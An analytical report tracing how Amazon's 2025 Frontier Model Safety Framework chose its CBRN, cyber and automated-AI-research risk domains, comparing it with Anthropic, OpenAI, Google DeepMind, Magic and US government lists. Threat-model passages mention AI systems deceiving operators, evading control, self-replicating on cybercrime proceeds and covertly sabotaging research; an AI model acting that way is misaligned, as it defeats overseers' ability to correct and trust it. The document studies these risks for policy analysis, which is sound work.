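# The risk areas in Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and where they came from

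## Risk lists in earlier safety frameworks, 2023 to early 2025

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025. The policy covers Amazon's frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Amazon names three areas where such a model could contribute to severe harm: the proliferation of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; offensive cyber operations; and automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do the work of building AI systems. For each area, Amazon describes a level of ability at which it must have safeguards in place before it releases the model to the public.

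Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, had all published similar policies before Amazon published its framework in February 2025. The US government had also twice listed dangers that it wanted developers to look for, and Amazon had signed two sets of voluntary commitments. Judging how much of its list Amazon worked out for itself first requires knowing what those earlier documents contained and the reasons given in them. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Amazon also sells access to other companies' models alongside its own, through its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

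### What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests its models for and what it does when a model reaches a set level. The idea came in 2023 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025.

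The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body on frontier AI safety, describes thresholds as levels set in advance that indicate when a model needs closer inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards (*Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) into effect on 15 October 2024. One threshold in the policy is a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Anthropic tests each notably more capable model against this threshold. If it cannot show that the model falls well short, it treats the model as having crossed the threshold. It must then protect the model against persistent attempts at misuse and secure the model's weights, the numerical parameters that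 make up the model, against theft by most non-state attackers. If these safeguards are not ready, Anthropic can use stopgaps such as blocking certain answers. If no adequate stopgap exists, it undertakes to withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one.

A risk domain is an area of possible severe harm, here CBRN weapons, for which a company sets tests and thresholds. In a misuse domain, the company usually tries to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task compared with other available tools such as internet search. A model that only repeats textbook content gives no uplift, even if the subject is alarming.

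The reliability of an uplift measurement depends on its baseline. Anthropic considers attackers who have money and up to a year but start with no specialist knowledge. It compares what they could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, and concedes that this comparison is hard to make in practice. The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) also excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, because otherwise one company's dangerous release would make the next company's look harmless.

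### The White House commitments and Anthropic's first policy

The first list that Amazon put its name to came from the US government. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the seven companies named in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice by a US privacy organisation. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having testers try deliberately to draw harmful behaviour out of them. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out where they must give the testing significant attention:

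- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model lowering the barriers to making or using a weapon;
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with the caveat that the same abilities can serve defenders;
- the effects of a model's interaction with other systems and its use of tools, up to the control of physical systems;
- the capacity of a model to copy itself;
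- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, nineteen months before Amazon's framework, already covered weapons and cyber operations, though not nuclear weapons. They did not include automated AI research, and the closest entry was self-replication. Each item came with only a phrase or so of explanation. The companies agreed to test their models and publish reports, but they set no capability level at which they would have to add safeguards or hold a model back.

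The commitments apply only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time. The scope clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, DALL-E 2 and Amazon's own Titan language models as examples of released models, which places Amazon among the frontier developers of the day. The commitments therefore did not cover Titan itself, but they would cover a successor more powerful than all the models then released.

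Two months later, on 19 September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. It dealt only with catastrophic risk, which Anthropic defined as large-scale devastation, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic identified two sources of such risk. The first was misuse, with CBRN and cyber threats as examples. Anthropic reasoned that a technology useful for both good and harm becomes more useful for harm as it grows more powerful. The second was autonomy and replication. Anthropic reasoned that because developers could not yet steer their systems reliably, a model able to spread and act by itself could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended.

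Anthropic presented these as working assumptions that it expected to revise. It started with biological weapons, expected some of the four CBRN fields to become more relevant to testing than others, and said that experts still disagreed about threat models, meaning who would use a model, how, and to what end. For autonomy it had a more definite measure, a list of tasks on which a 50 per cent aggregate success rate would indicate that a model was beginning to be able to replicate itself. Anthropic developed those tests in consultation with the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. It had not yet set a separate threshold for AI systems speeding up AI research.

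The second government list appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained, general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The definition gave three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons; enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities; and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. This list added nuclear weapons to the chemical, biological and radiological ones, and Amazon later named its second domain "offensive cyber operations". The order's third example concerned loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts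 against its operators' intentions and that they cannot stop or correct it, whereas Amazon's third domain is automated AI research. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a few weeks before Amazon published its framework.

### What Amazon told the UK government in 2023

Amazon first publicly described how it thought about severe risk that same autumn. Ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government asked leading companies to set out their safety policies under a series of headings. Under one of these, responsible capability scaling, the government in effect asked for a frontier safety framework, covering how each company makes decisions about increasingly capable models and under what conditions it would consider further deployment or development unsafe.

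Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes a method for assessing risk but doesn't list risk areas. Amazon wrote that reliably measuring frontier capabilities was still an evolving science. For its Titan models, it combined an analysis of likely uses, threat modelling and red-teaming. It asked whether a model made harm by a malicious person more likely or more severe than access to the internet alone would, which is a test of uplift, though Amazon didn't use that word. Amazon reported that Titan added no safety risk by this test, and it described no condition under which it would stop.

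Elsewhere in the statement, Amazon gave examples of the risks it tested for, which were those of a commercial software product: usefulness for the purpose, controllability, privacy, security, fairness, safety, robustness, explainability, veracity and alignment. Weapons come up in its rules for customers, which forbid them to use AWS's AI services to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation. That rule covers what a customer does with a service and has little to do with what a model might be able to teach someone.

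Amazon also listed questions that it thought the field had to answer before anyone could measure capabilities objectively. It wanted a shared definition of a capability, provable ways to constrain what a model does with its abilities, and a finer understanding of how capability relates to risk, since it thought the two did not necessarily go together. About sixteen months later, it published a framework built around capability thresholds, so either its view had changed or it had accepted the form that other developers were using.

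Amazon's statement opens by attributing its perspective on AI to its "dual role" as a developer of the technology and a deployer of AI tools and services. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS product through which customers use models from several companies, already offered Anthropic's Claude at the time, so Amazon was selling a model covered by another company's framework while it had no framework for its own Titan models.

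Other companies answered the same request differently. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, told the summit that it was setting up a team called Preparedness to track risks in cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. Both companies were answering for the same summit, so timing does not explain the difference. Amazon may have seen less need for a list because it judged that Titan added nothing to existing risks, though it did not give that as a reason.

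### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made its list a policy on 18 December 2023 with the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, under which it tracks four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. It grades each from low to critical. After safeguards, a model must score medium or below in every category before OpenAI may deploy it, and high or below before OpenAI may develop it further.

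OpenAI gave more reasons than anyone before it, though most of them explain why it keeps the categories separate:

- Testers can draw more out of a model by tuning it for one field at a time, and abilities in different fields may improve at different speeds, so a rise in any single category has to be enough to trigger a response.
- Separate categories let specialists build the tests for their own field.
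- They also allow narrow countermeasures in place of broad and disruptive ones.

OpenAI added that the categories interact, and that it had grouped some risks for operational convenience and to keep the list compact.

OpenAI explained its choice of these four in a single sentence, saying it had tried to find the minimal set of "tripwires" that any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision would have to set off. A short list might be enough if every disaster a company can imagine requires at least one of a few abilities, but it could still miss disasters the company hasn't imagined. OpenAI called the list almost certainly incomplete and set up a standing process to look for "unknown unknowns".

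This framework places automated AI research under model autonomy, next to self-replication. OpenAI worried that a model able to do AI research entirely by itself could improve itself, become better at improving itself, and gain new capabilities faster than people could anticipate or react to.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was the first of the three to give AI research a domain of its own. Google DeepMind (2024) announced its policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, on 17 May 2024 with four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development. Under the framework, the company identifies the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm in a domain, then defines the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. The company said it chose these domains because its preliminary research suggested that future models were most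 likely to pose risks in them.

Google DeepMind also gave a rationale for each threshold. Its rationale for AI research was mainly about proliferation, whereas OpenAI's was about losing the ability to keep up. A model that greatly speeds up AI development could, if its owner managed it badly, help malicious actors build advanced systems of their own. At the higher of Google DeepMind's two levels, where a model could automate the whole process at low cost, anyone with enough computing power could soon reach abilities beyond those in all the other domains. If a later company adopted the domain without explanation, readers would have to guess which argument it accepted.

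Google DeepMind left chemical, radiological and nuclear risks out of its May 2024 list but named them as candidates for inclusion, explaining that it already tested for them outside the framework. Its list therefore covered fewer weapons risks than the one the US government had drawn up the previous October. Google DeepMind also named misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against people, as a possible addition.

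Organizations in this small field commonly drew on one another's work and usually acknowledged it, as both companies did. OpenAI pointed to METR's work on responsible scaling policies as a contribution in the same area. Google DeepMind referred readers to the UK government's paper on emerging safety processes, to METR, and to the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and it thanked METR for its expertise.

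### What the companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Amazon calls these the Korea commitments. Three companies had already chosen to write a frontier safety framework, and now all sixteen undertook to write one by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

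According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory must publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. Its obligations on thresholds are the most specific part:

- The company must set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and must monitor how close its models come to them.
- It should define the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including its home government as appropriate, and in line with international agreements to which that government is a party.
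- It should explain how it decided on the thresholds, and give specific examples of situations where a model would pose an intolerable risk.
- It must set out how it will keep risks below the thresholds, and what it will do if a model meets or exceeds them. In the extreme, if no mitigation is enough, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

The signatories also promised to be open about how they carry out these commitments, unless publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They must explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks.

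The commitments do not specify any risk domains, so each signatory had to choose its own. The text does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or AI research, and it mentions cybersecurity only as a way to protect a company's unreleased model weights. It also allows signatories to define thresholds based on capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which they deploy the model.

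The omission looks deliberate when the text is compared with the White House commitments. The Seoul signatories reaffirmed nearly the same list of good practices, from red-teaming to bug reporting to research on societal risks, in nearly the same order. But the White House version specified red-teaming on national security concerns such as bio and cyber, while the Seoul version refers to "severe and novel threats". The sixteen signatories came from several continents and included Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, so they may have found the general phrase easier to agree to. The closest the Seoul text comes to naming specific risks is its clause on international agreements, which for a US company could include the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.

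The governments' own agreement was more specific. At the close of the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work together on thresholds for severe AI risks, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives help with building biological and chemical weapons as an example of such a risk. The agreement set out work for the governments and put no duty on the companies.

Amazon's endorsement was as general as the commitments. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and head of global public policy, called the commitments in many ways the culmination of a multi-year effort to establish global norms. He agreed that companies should be transparent about how they manage the potential risks of frontier models, but he did not mention any particular risk. So in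 May 2024 Amazon had still not said publicly which severe harms it would set thresholds for. It had committed only to a deadline and to explaining whatever thresholds it chose.

### METR's comparison and the Frontier Model Forum

A company writing its first framework in the following nine months could draw on existing policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024) sets out, with excerpts, the elements shared by the three policies then in existence, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and presents them as an expansion of the broad aims agreed at Seoul. METR later recalled that this first edition had noted capability thresholds in each policy, and gave as examples help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication, and automated AI research and development. All of these except autonomous replication correspond to Amazon's domains,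 although Amazon's first domain covers more than biology.

METR had also identified other elements the policies shared, including security for model weights, limits on deployment, conditions for halting, tests designed to bring out a model's full ability, and rules on how often to test. This was close to a template for a company writing its first policy. But it reflected the choices of three companies, and some of their reasons, reviewed above, were only a sentence long.

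The other shared source, the Frontier Model Forum, was partly private. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body, and Amazon and Meta joined it in May 2024. In its announcement of the new members, the Forum wrote that its firms share lessons and work towards a common understanding of how frontier AI might threaten public safety and how to evaluate and mitigate such threats. New members had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of building in safety measures. Membership gave Amazon regular contact with the companies that had already written frameworks, but outsiders cannot trace what they shared.

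The Forum's publications are open to anyone. In December 2024 it issued a preliminary taxonomy of the safety evaluations that developers run before releasing a model. The taxonomy classifies tests, so it could give a company terms for describing how it evaluates its models. Conversations among Forum members probably had more influence on which harms companies tested for, and Anthropic cited those conversations, which is some evidence of their influence.

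### Revisions before the Paris summit

Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, five months after Amazon joined the Forum. The new list had full thresholds in two domains, CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research and development. Anthropic based the choice on research reports it had commissioned, public research, discussions with experts, forecasters, internal debate, and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. This is the fullest account any of the three gave of how it chose its list, but it covers only the sources Anthropic used. The arguments for each domain appear elsewhere in the document.

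On weapons, Anthropic argued that a model that helps people with little training could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass harm, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. In cyber operations, the abilities that help an attacker may also help a defender, so Anthropic set no threshold. It placed the domain under ongoing assessment instead, and promised to test for cyber abilities and consult experts. By late 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both set cyber thresholds, while Anthropic, the company with the longest experience of these policies, doubted that it knew enough to set one.

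Anthropic set a threshold for AI research because automated research could bring rapid, unpredictable advances that outpace a developer's ability to evaluate them, and because it might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. This resembles OpenAI's argument about speed. At the same time, Anthropic changed autonomous replication from one of the original triggers for stronger safeguards to a checkpoint that prompts further evaluation. It admitted that it had set the old trigger partly to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and it no longer believed that the abilities it first had in mind required the stronger safeguards. Anthropic still left out persuasion, which it said it did not yet understand well enough.

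Google DeepMind (2025) published the second version of its framework on 4 February 2025, the week before the Paris summit. It divided the risks into misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The misuse part now covered CBRN weapons as a whole, cyber operations, and machine learning research and development, and autonomy was no longer a separate domain. Google DeepMind had announced the year before that it intended to address misaligned AI, and it acted on this by including deceptive alignment.

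OpenAI made no such change before the Paris summit. Its 7 February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments still described the scoring rules of the Preparedness Framework and linked to the beta text of December 2023 (OpenAI, 2025). The company's published categories were therefore still cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy (which included AI research).

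## What Amazon published in February 2025

Amazon printed no date on its framework. Other evidence places the release in February 2025, in connection with the Paris AI Action Summit, but does not establish the exact day. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish by the summit, a deadline that fell on 10 February according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the UN telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025). The name of the file Amazon posted includes the figures 2-7 and 2-9. If these are dates, Amazon finished the text on 9 February, the day before the deadline. METR (2025) included the file in the March edition of its comparison of company policies. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), who work at Amazon, wrote in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* that the company published it "as part of the Paris AI summit".

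In the framework itself, Amazon mentions only the Korea commitments and says the document is consistent with them. The framework opens with one of Amazon's leadership principles, "Success and Scale Bring Broad Responsibility", and then makes its central promise that Amazon will not deploy a frontier model that exceeds a set risk threshold unless appropriate safeguards are in place. The promise covers only models Amazon develops, and Amazon does not define which of them count as frontier models. Amazon thanks METR for feedback but does not say what the feedback changed.

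The document is eight pages long. The three risk domains and their thresholds take up one page, and an appendix on Amazon's general security practices takes up nearly three.

### The three domains and their thresholds

Amazon sets a level of ability for each domain, which it calls a Critical Capability Threshold. A model that reaches this level could do significant harm to the public if someone misused it.

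| Domain | Assumed user | What the model must make possible | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons proliferation | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Reliably producing and deploying a CBRN weapon, through expert-level, interactive instruction | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Offensive cyber operations | A moderately skilled person, such as one with an undergraduate's grasp of offensive cyber work | Discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their development and exploitation | Other publicly available research or tools |
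| Automated AI research and development | None | Taking over from people the whole job of researching, building and deploying frontier models, where the resulting models will pose severe risk | None |

In the CBRN domain, Amazon is concerned that a model could guide malicious people in making and using a weapon. A model crosses the threshold only if it meets several conditions at once. Its instruction must be interactive and at an expert's level, so a model that only recites published documents would not qualify. It must enable the user to both produce and deploy the weapon reliably, which means help with one difficult step would not be enough. The user must also start without expertise. A model that helped a trained chemist make a deadlier agent would not cross the threshold, although the chemist would be a malicious actor under Amazon's description of the domain.

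Amazon assumes a more capable user for cyber operations. To reach the threshold, a model must help this user find new, high-value software flaws and automate what follows, which presumably means writing and running code that exploits them. A model that only made phishing cheaper or helped criminals use known flaws on a large scale would stay below the threshold.

Amazon's own evaluators have described this user inconsistently. Krishna and colleagues give the threshold once as enabling "a non-expert" to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and once as enabling "moderately skilled actors". A beginner needs more help than someone with degree-level knowledge, so the two versions would set different thresholds.

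For both weapons and cyber operations, Amazon judges a model's risk by comparison with public research and existing tools, such as internet search. It describes uplift studies as controlled trials in which one group has the model and another does not, a description taken from the Frontier Model Forum's December 2024 taxonomy. Amazon does not specify whether another company's model counts as an existing tool, whereas Anthropic's first policy had excluded such models.

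A model meets the threshold for automated AI research if it can fully replace human researchers, from research through deployment. The threshold doesn't refer to a user or a baseline. A model that doubled the speed of a research team would not qualify, nor would one that ran every experiment while people chose the questions. The system must also be able to build frontier models that will pose severe risk, such as models that speed up the development of enhanced CBRN weapons and offensive cyber methods. Read literally, the threshold excludes a system that could build only harmless models without human help. Amazon does not explain how a tester could know in advance what the models a system would build could do.

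### The reasons Amazon gave for its list

One sentence in the framework serves as a rule for choosing risks by limiting the framework to severe dangers that are "unique to frontier AI models", that arise as the models grow larger and more capable, and that call for specialised testing and protection. Amazon doesn't describe how it looked for risks that met these criteria, or which candidates it considered and dropped.

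The other sentences that bear on why a domain is on the list all stand beside the thresholds. There are two for each domain:

- **CBRN weapons:** a model may be able to guide malicious actors in developing and deploying them. It may also give people material uplift beyond public research and existing tools.
- **Offensive cyber operations:** malicious actors could use a model to compromise digital systems in order to cause harm. The sentence about uplift appears again in nearly the same words.
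- **Automated AI research:** it could speed up the discovery of AI capabilities that the world will need to solve global problems. It could also speed up the development of models that pose greater CBRN, cyber or other severe risks.

In its sentences on weapons and cyber operations, Amazon describes a danger but doesn't argue that models are approaching it. It also gives no reason for setting the threshold at a non-expert for weapons and a moderately skilled person for cyber operations. Automated AI research is the only domain where Amazon claims that one ability leads to further dangers, and the only one where it mentions a benefit.

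Amazon had agreed at Seoul to explain how it decided on its thresholds, and these six sentences are the framework's only explanation. Outside its security appendix, the framework cites two documents, the Seoul commitments and the Forum's taxonomy. It uses the taxonomy to explain how Amazon tests models, so neither document supplies evidence about the dangers.

The domains fit Amazon's rule unevenly. CBRN weapons are plainly a severe risk, and testing for them requires specialists, whom Amazon says it brings in from outside firms and universities. The risk is "unique" to frontier models only on a narrow reading, since states and terrorist groups sought such weapons long before language models existed. A frontier model could add patient, expert teaching for someone with no training. The uplift test isolates that addition by comparing the model with public tools, so it largely covers what "unique"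 is meant to capture.

Under the same reading, cyber operations still qualify even though attackers already have automated tools. Severity is less clear in this domain. Amazon refers to high-value vulnerabilities but sets no scale of damage, and its framework never defines "severe", whereas Anthropic's first policy gave rough figures for catastrophic harm.

Only a very advanced AI system could fully automate AI research, so this risk is specific to frontier models. The harm would be indirect, coming from the models that the system helped to build. Amazon describes no testing method designed for this risk. Uplift studies measure how much a person gains from using a model, so they are poorly suited to a threshold at which people are no longer involved in the work. The safeguards that Amazon lists are also a poor fit. They include filters that block malicious prompts and harmful answers, but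 a request to improve a training run may look the same whether or not the resulting model is dangerous.

Amazon also left out risks that would meet the rule. For example, a model that deceived the people running it could cause severe harm, would become more dangerous as it grew more capable, and would need its own tests.

### Misuse and loss of control

The framework has no domain or threshold for loss of control, which follows from how Amazon defines a threshold. Thresholds cover abilities that could do significant harm "if misused", so Amazon designs its protections against people. Its Safety Measures are meant to stop users from drawing a dangerous ability out of a released model, and its Security Measures are meant to stop intruders from reaching the model's weights or disabling its guardrails.

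The framework covers alignment, but Amazon uses the term in a narrower sense. Amazon trains its models on examples and human feedback so that they meet its design goals for responsible AI, and it tries to make that training hard for a malicious customer to undo.

Amazon kept to this approach later in 2025. On 31 October, it filed its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) under a voluntary reporting scheme. It had to describe how it defines and classifies AI risks, and it pointed to the thresholds in its framework. In describing how it manages risks, it singled out those that come from misuse.

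One practical reason to limit thresholds to misuse is that testers can have people do a task with and without a model and compare the results. No similar baseline exists for a system's tendency to resist control. Amazon does not give this reason, so it is unknown whether the company considered loss of control and decided to leave it out.

Automated AI research fits awkwardly in a policy about misuse, since its threshold can be met without a malicious person. Amazon includes it because it could make CBRN and cyber threats arrive faster, and adds "or other severe risks" without naming any. That phrase is the only part of the list that covers dangers outside weapons and cyberattacks, and it could in principle include loss of control.

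In July 2025, five months after the framework, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, by Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, gave a different reason for Amazon's inclusion of automated AI research. It said that AI systems might come to improve one another with minimal human oversight, and that if these cycles were misaligned, they could allow covert sabotage or the rapid spread of harmful mechanisms. This is close to an argument about loss of control. The framework does not mention sabotage, misaligned systems or a lack of oversight. Amazon's staff may have had the argument in mind in February and left it out, or they may have added it later. Krishna and colleagues repeated the passage word for word in the paper on Nova 2.0 Lite.

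### From test to release

Amazon describes a procedure that runs from training to launch:

1. It evaluates a frontier model during training and again before deployment. Once the model is in use, Amazon evaluates it again before any major update that could meaningfully improve its abilities.
2. A maximal capability evaluation looks for the most that the model can do in each domain. It combines automated benchmarks, red-teaming by experts and uplift studies, because Amazon expects that a single test will seldom settle the question.
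3. If the model exceeds a threshold, the evaluation team reports this to the senior vice president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer and legal counsel.
4. Senior leaders review the plan for safeguards and for checking that they work, and must approve the safeguards before deployment. These can include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering prompts and answers, and tightening security around the weights.
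5. A safeguards evaluation tests whether the protections are adequate. If they are not, Amazon holds the model back until it has found and applied better ones.
6. Senior leaders review the results of that evaluation when they decide whether to release the model.
7. At launch, Amazon publishes information about the safety and security evaluation, for example in the model's service card.

The terms "maximal capability evaluation" and "safeguards evaluation" match the categories in the Forum's taxonomy, which Amazon cites at this point. Amazon sets no score at which a model counts as having reached a threshold. It commits only to choosing tests that correlate with the threshold as closely as possible, so its evaluators must judge whether a model has reached it. It also sets no lower warning level that would start the work on safeguards early.

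Outside firms help with the testing, but Amazon makes the release decision itself. The report's recipients include the executive responsible for developing the model, who has an obvious interest in releasing it. The chief security officer and the lawyers are presumably included as a counterweight, though Amazon does not say whether any of them could block a release alone.

### The limit to deployment

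Amazon can withhold deployment at every stage of this procedure, but it doesn't promise to stop training a model that reaches a threshold, or to stop using it internally. The Seoul commitments went further, ruling out development as well as deployment in the extreme case. AWSInsider (2024), a trade publication about Amazon's cloud business, reported that signatories had agreed to "kill development of AI systems that are beyond saving". In the Nova Premier paper, Krishna and colleagues describe the consequence of crossing one of Amazon's thresholds as "additional safeguards or a pause in deployment".

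Limiting deployment addresses most of the danger from weapons and cyberattacks, because Amazon is mainly concerned about outsiders, who can reach a model only if the company releases it or someone steals it. The Security Measures address theft.

Automated AI research could become dangerous before deployment. A company that trained a model able to replace AI researchers could set it to work on a successor months before any customer had access. Tests during training might reveal the ability, and senior leaders would then receive a report. But Amazon defines its Safety Measures as preventing people from drawing out an ability after deployment, and its Security Measures as keeping out unauthorised users. Neither would restrain an authorised Amazon team running the model on the company's own servers before deployment.

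Any model that automated researchers built would face the same tests, so a successor with dangerous biological or cyber abilities would be tested against the threshold for that domain before release. Amazon says it included automated research because it could speed up the development of such models. The tests address harm that reaches the public through a release, but not a system that acts against its operators inside the company, or research that moves too fast for evaluators to keep up. OpenAI and Anthropic had both written about research outpacing evaluators before Amazon published.

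Amazon's commitments are more naturally read as covering only public deployment. In the overview, Amazon writes that a model over a threshold "will not be publicly deployed" without mitigations, and the governance section refers to public release. Some sentences refer simply to deploying a model, which could include deployment to Amazon's own staff.

Krishna and colleagues' paper on Nova 2.0 Lite includes a statement from METR, which says Amazon gave it information that put an upper limit on the delay between the model's first internal use and its public deployment. This made METR more confident that the test results did not severely underestimate the risk from automated AI research. A shorter delay gives a model less time to do research that nobody outside the company knows about. Amazon's framework did not require it to give METR this information.

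### Other harms and the annual review

Amazon presents the framework as a complement to its wider work on responsible AI, which covers "eight key dimensions". The framework says that safety and security are among them but doesn't list the rest. Amazon's G7 report gives privacy, fairness and veracity as other areas in which testers probe its models. Amazon's *Building trust into AI* divides the whole effort into four phases: pretraining, post-training, evaluation and frontier-risk assessment. The company therefore treats the frontier risks as one part of a larger programme.

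This division explains why bias and privacy are missing from the framework's thresholds, but it does less to explain why loss of control is missing. In 2023 Amazon told the UK government that it tested for controllability, among other qualities, but the framework does not indicate whether the wider programme would deal with a model that resists its operators.

Amazon calls the framework a living document, so the list of risk areas may change. It promises to revisit the framework at least annually and after significant technological developments, and to update it "as necessary". A review could therefore end with no change, and Amazon doesn't commit to announcing that outcome. It commits to working with governments, experts and other companies so that its thresholds account for changing and possibly new threats. It also expects bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum to give it a chance to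 adopt recommendations from other leading developers, which is the closest it comes to acknowledging that it learns from their policies. In January 2026, Krishna and colleagues were still citing the original file and testing Nova 2.0 Lite against the same three thresholds.

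## How Amazon's three risk areas compare with earlier ones

No document published before February 2025 had exactly the same list of risk areas as Amazon's, though several differed by only one entry. Similar lists are weak evidence of borrowing, since almost anyone who asked how a language model could help cause mass harm would think of weapons and hacking. Shared wording in the thresholds is better evidence, especially an unusual phrase or a condition that a company could easily have left out.

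When Amazon published its framework, Anthropic's policy of October 2024, OpenAI's of December 2023 and Google DeepMind's of 4 February 2025 were already in force. President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 the month before, but policy writers could still read its definition of a dangerous model. The table below gives the user the writers had in mind, the task the model must make possible, and the number of levels.

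| Domain | Amazon | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | "a non-subject matter expert"; "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon"; one level | People with "basic technical backgrounds"; "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons"; one level | High: "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" can create a threat. Critical: "anyone" can. Four levels | "a low-resourced actor"; more "ability to cause a mass casualty event"; one level | Non-experts; design, synthesise, acquire or use a weapon; no levels |
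| Cyber operations | "a moderately skilled actor"; "discover new, high-value vulnerabilities" and automate their exploitation; one level | No threshold; "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" under assessment | No user. High: "high-value exploits against hardened targets without human intervention". Four levels | No skill level given; far cheaper "end-to-end cyberattacks", or help with "high impact cyber attacks"; two levels | No user; "offensive cyber operations" through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities; no levels |
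| Automated AI research | No user; "replacing human researchers" in building dangerous models; one level | No user; do the work of an "entry-level remote-only Researcher", or cause "dramatic acceleration"; one level | Part of model autonomy. Critical: "conduct AI research fully autonomously". Four levels | Double the pace of progress, or "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline"; two levels | No entry; the order listed evasion of human control |

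### Which list came closest

Google DeepMind set misuse thresholds in the same three domains as Amazon, and its only extra entry is deceptive alignment. Amazon would have had to copy that version quickly. If the figures in Amazon's file name are dates, it had a near-final text on 7 February, three days after Google DeepMind published. But Google DeepMind's first version had been public since May 2024. That version already used the term "Critical Capability Levels", according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents. Amazon's term is "Critical Capability Thresholds".

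Anthropic covered the same three subjects but had no threshold for cyber operations. Adding a full threshold there would produce Amazon's list. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, which gave the two companies a further reason to talk.

OpenAI's list fits least well, because it included persuasion and made AI research only one part of model autonomy.

The nearest wording comes from a smaller company. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, is one of the twelve developers in METR's March 2025 comparison, and its thresholds resemble Amazon's in all three domains:

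- On weapons, Magic describes "expert-level guidance" with which a non-expert could make a pandemic agent. Amazon describes "expert-level, interactive instruction" for a non-expert.
- On cyberattacks, one of Magic's examples is an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Amazon's example is someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work.
- On AI research, Magic's model can "effectively replace high-level machine learning researchers" and may spread or enhance other dangerous abilities. Amazon's model replaces human researchers and builds models that pose severe risks.

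METR also links to a heading in Magic's policy, "Critical Capability Threshold", which is the term Amazon uses. Magic probably published first, because METR lists its policy fourth of twelve and Amazon's tenth, apparently in order of publication. Of the weapons Amazon lists, Magic covered only biological ones. Magic also had a fourth threat model, a model that keeps itself running on the proceeds of cybercrime and makes copies of itself. Amazon does not mention Magic, and both companies could have picked up these phrases from a third party.

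### Where Amazon drew its lines

Amazon set one threshold in each domain, and the thresholds fall at different heights on the other companies' scales.

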